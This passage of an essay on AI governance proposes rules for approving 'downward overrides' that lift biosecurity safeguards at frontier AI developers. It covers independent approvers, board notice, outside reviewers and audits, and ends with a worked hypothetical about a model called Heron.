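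Written dissent has a drawback too. Staff who expect regulators or a court to read their comments may write less frankly, or raise their doubts only in conversation. Asking each person for a numerical estimate as well as a comment helps a little, because a missing estimate is easier to notice than a softened sentence.

### Who has to agree

Adding safeguards should be quick. Any one of a few named safety staff could impose them the same day, and executives would review the decision afterwards. OpenAI has a fast track for its Safety Advisory Group when a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, but its leadership still makes the final decision. If a developer later wants to lift the safeguards, it should treat that as a downward override. Under this rule, Google DeepMind would have had to publish its reasons for withdrawing Deep Think's precautionary designation.

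A downward override should have to pass four checks.

First, whoever approves an override should be independent of the product team. METR's draft divides responsibility among four groups. The heads of research and product own the risks that their work creates. A chief risk officer, or another manager who doesn't run those activities, supports and monitors the process. A board committee or independent council oversees it, and an internal auditor reports on whether it works. Under an override rule, the head of product could request an override, but the chief risk officer would have to approve it. The chief risk officer's pay could not depend on the launch, a restriction similar to the one for bank officers who approve overrides.

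Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether such a separation exists. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, cites a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. A rule that named the approver and required the developer to notify the board before replacing that person would make such disputes easier to settle.

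The developer should notify the board before the override takes effect. Ten working days' notice would give directors time to read the evidence and object. Williams and Freund go further, proposing that Anthropic should need board approval to deploy any model above a certain capability level, which they think would impose relatively little burden. Board approval would add accountability, but directors also have a duty to the company's finances and may know little about virology, so they could not replace expert reviewers.

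Two outside reviewers would then examine the full evidence. Anthropic's policy sets sensible conditions for its own external reviewers. They may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone there, and their organization should not depend entirely on companies like it for revenue and success. METR's draft adds two useful protections. A company may not normally delay publication of outside evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. If it cannot find a qualified evaluator, it must increase its safety margin, so that a shortage of reviewers doesn't make approval easier.

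Finally, if the reviewers disagree, the safeguards stay. This follows from the formula. If one reviewer puts p at 1% and the other at 10%, and the company has no reason to trust one more than the other, the average is 5.5%, well above the 2% limit. One excessively cautious reviewer could then block every override. To prevent this, a reviewer who objects should have to name evidence that would change their mind. If they cannot, the board could replace them, as long as it publishes the objection.

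### Auditing the overrides

These checks depend on people following them, and the chief executive could pressure everyone involved except the outside reviewers and the board. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues for a team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. Such a team could receive reports from whistleblowers and keep the register of cut-offs, so that nobody under pressure to launch could alter it. The paper acknowledges that internal audit slows work down, can be captured by senior managers, and depends on the auditors' ability to recognize bad practice.

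*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of audit. Auditors can examine the model, including whether its dangerous-capability tests are valid; the systems around it, such as monitoring and security; or the governance of decisions, which explicitly includes override controls. Governance audits cost the least and stay valid the longest, because a company changes its models much more often than its lines of authority.

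But governance audits alone would not be enough. Auditors who checked only for the right signatures would have found nothing wrong with Anthropic's precautionary designation of Claude Opus 4 and would have missed the eleven-month gap in its classifiers. An audit of the surrounding systems might have found it. For a downward override, auditors should also examine the model's tests, since the decision depends on them.

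Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major new models appear about every 110 days, so a company might release three more models before an annual audit examined an override. They list rapid reviews, carried out when needed, as an option. A downward override could trigger one automatically.

Internal auditors still work for the company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that outsiders check whether a developer follows its own framework. It distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough to control the risk. A compliance reviewer has little to check if the framework only calls for holistic judgment. Under the rules above, the reviewer could check whether staff registered the cut-offs before testing, whether the approver was independent, and whether the company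 logged a retired test.

They describe three levels of ambition:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A large accounting firm | An accounting firm and an AI evaluation firm | An accounting firm and experts in the relevant fields |
| Evidence | Published policies and organization charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also operational and technical records |
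| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company has not complied | No delay | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in key areas |

The minimalist version would be almost useless for overrides, because the reviewer would see only policies and organization charts, not the override record. The middle version is probably enough to check the procedure, but judging the evidence would require the comprehensive one. The auditors that six AI companies have agreed to hire under the White House accord face the same choice.

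Homewood and colleagues also discuss the drawbacks. Reviewers may leak secrets, and one study they cite counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Reviews take managers' time, and a poor one can create false confidence. Staff may censor themselves in interviews, though some may tell a reviewer about problems they have hidden from senior management. Companies can reduce the security risk by letting reviewers read sensitive files only in a secure room and logging what they open.

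Another weakness is that a long report can bury the reason for a decision. A safety case lists the evidence for each claim separately, so a reviewer can find the weakest claim. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both intend to use safety cases for high-risk models, and a downward override could require a short one. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, METR's draft requires both a governance board and an outside organization to approve the safety case before the company uses the model internally. This approval matters more than the format, because a company can write a persuasive safety case for a bad decision.

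### Heron's override under these rules

The hypothetical company that developed Heron and wanted to launch in three weeks can now apply for its downward override. Heron exceeded the cut-offs on two of the three tests, ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench. Before testing, staff had registered an estimate that a model with such results would have a 40% chance of being over the threshold, which is above the company's limit of 2%.

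The head of product gives three reasons for clearing Heron:

- ProtocolQA is saturated. This is true of every recent model, so it is an objection to the test. The company may replace ProtocolQA, but if it simply drops the test, Heron's result changes and the company must log a downward override. The request fails on this ground.
- Heron exceeded the BioLP-Bench cut-off only after elicitation, which most customers will not attempt. Staff had registered the elicitation plan in advance, so this ground fails too.
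- Novices did only modestly better with Heron. This is a fact about Heron, and the chief risk officer considers it.

Nine of the 30 novices with Heron succeeded. The success rate in the group without it implies about six successes if Heron had no effect and about 12 if it doubled that rate. Nine is about equally likely in either case, so the trial hardly changes the 40% estimate. The chief risk officer rejects the request, and it does not go to the board.

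The company spends two months building the safeguards and launches Heron about six weeks late. Meanwhile it runs a larger trial with 300 novices. Of the 150 who use Heron, 33 succeed (22%), compared with 30 of the 150 who do not (20%). The gap is 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to +11, which excludes the 20-point gap that doubling the success rate would produce.

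The head of product applies again. This time the chief risk officer approves, the board receives notice and does not object, and two outside reviewers examine the evidence. Both accept the statistics but disagree about how likely a harmless laboratory task is to miss a real danger.

One reviewer thinks that if Heron had crossed the threshold, there would be only a 1-in-50 chance of a result this reassuring, which lowers p from 40% to 1.3%. The other notices that the novices could not send Heron photographs of their failed experiments, so she puts the chance at 1 in 10, which lowers p only to about 6%. The safeguards stay because the reviewers disagree.

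She also has to say what would change her mind, and she asks for a trial with photographs. The company runs one and again finds almost no benefit. She lowers her estimate to 1 in 40, which gives a p of 1.6%, and both reviewers' figures are now below the limit. The company may go ahead, starting with exemptions for more vetted laboratories. The override expires after six months, or earlier if new elicitation methods substantially raise Heron's scores.

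Asking the reviewers for numbers revealed a specific disagreement that the company could test, even though the numbers are informed guesses and nobody will ever know whether 1 in 40 was right. The company had already launched Heron with safeguards by the time it got the override, so it could no longer use the override to keep its launch date.

The rules would have been much less effective if staff had registered a BioLP-Bench cut-off of 45% at the start. Heron would then have exceeded only one cut-off, and the company could have cleared the model without an override. The outside reviewers should therefore see the cut-offs before testing begins, while nobody yet knows which models will exceed them.
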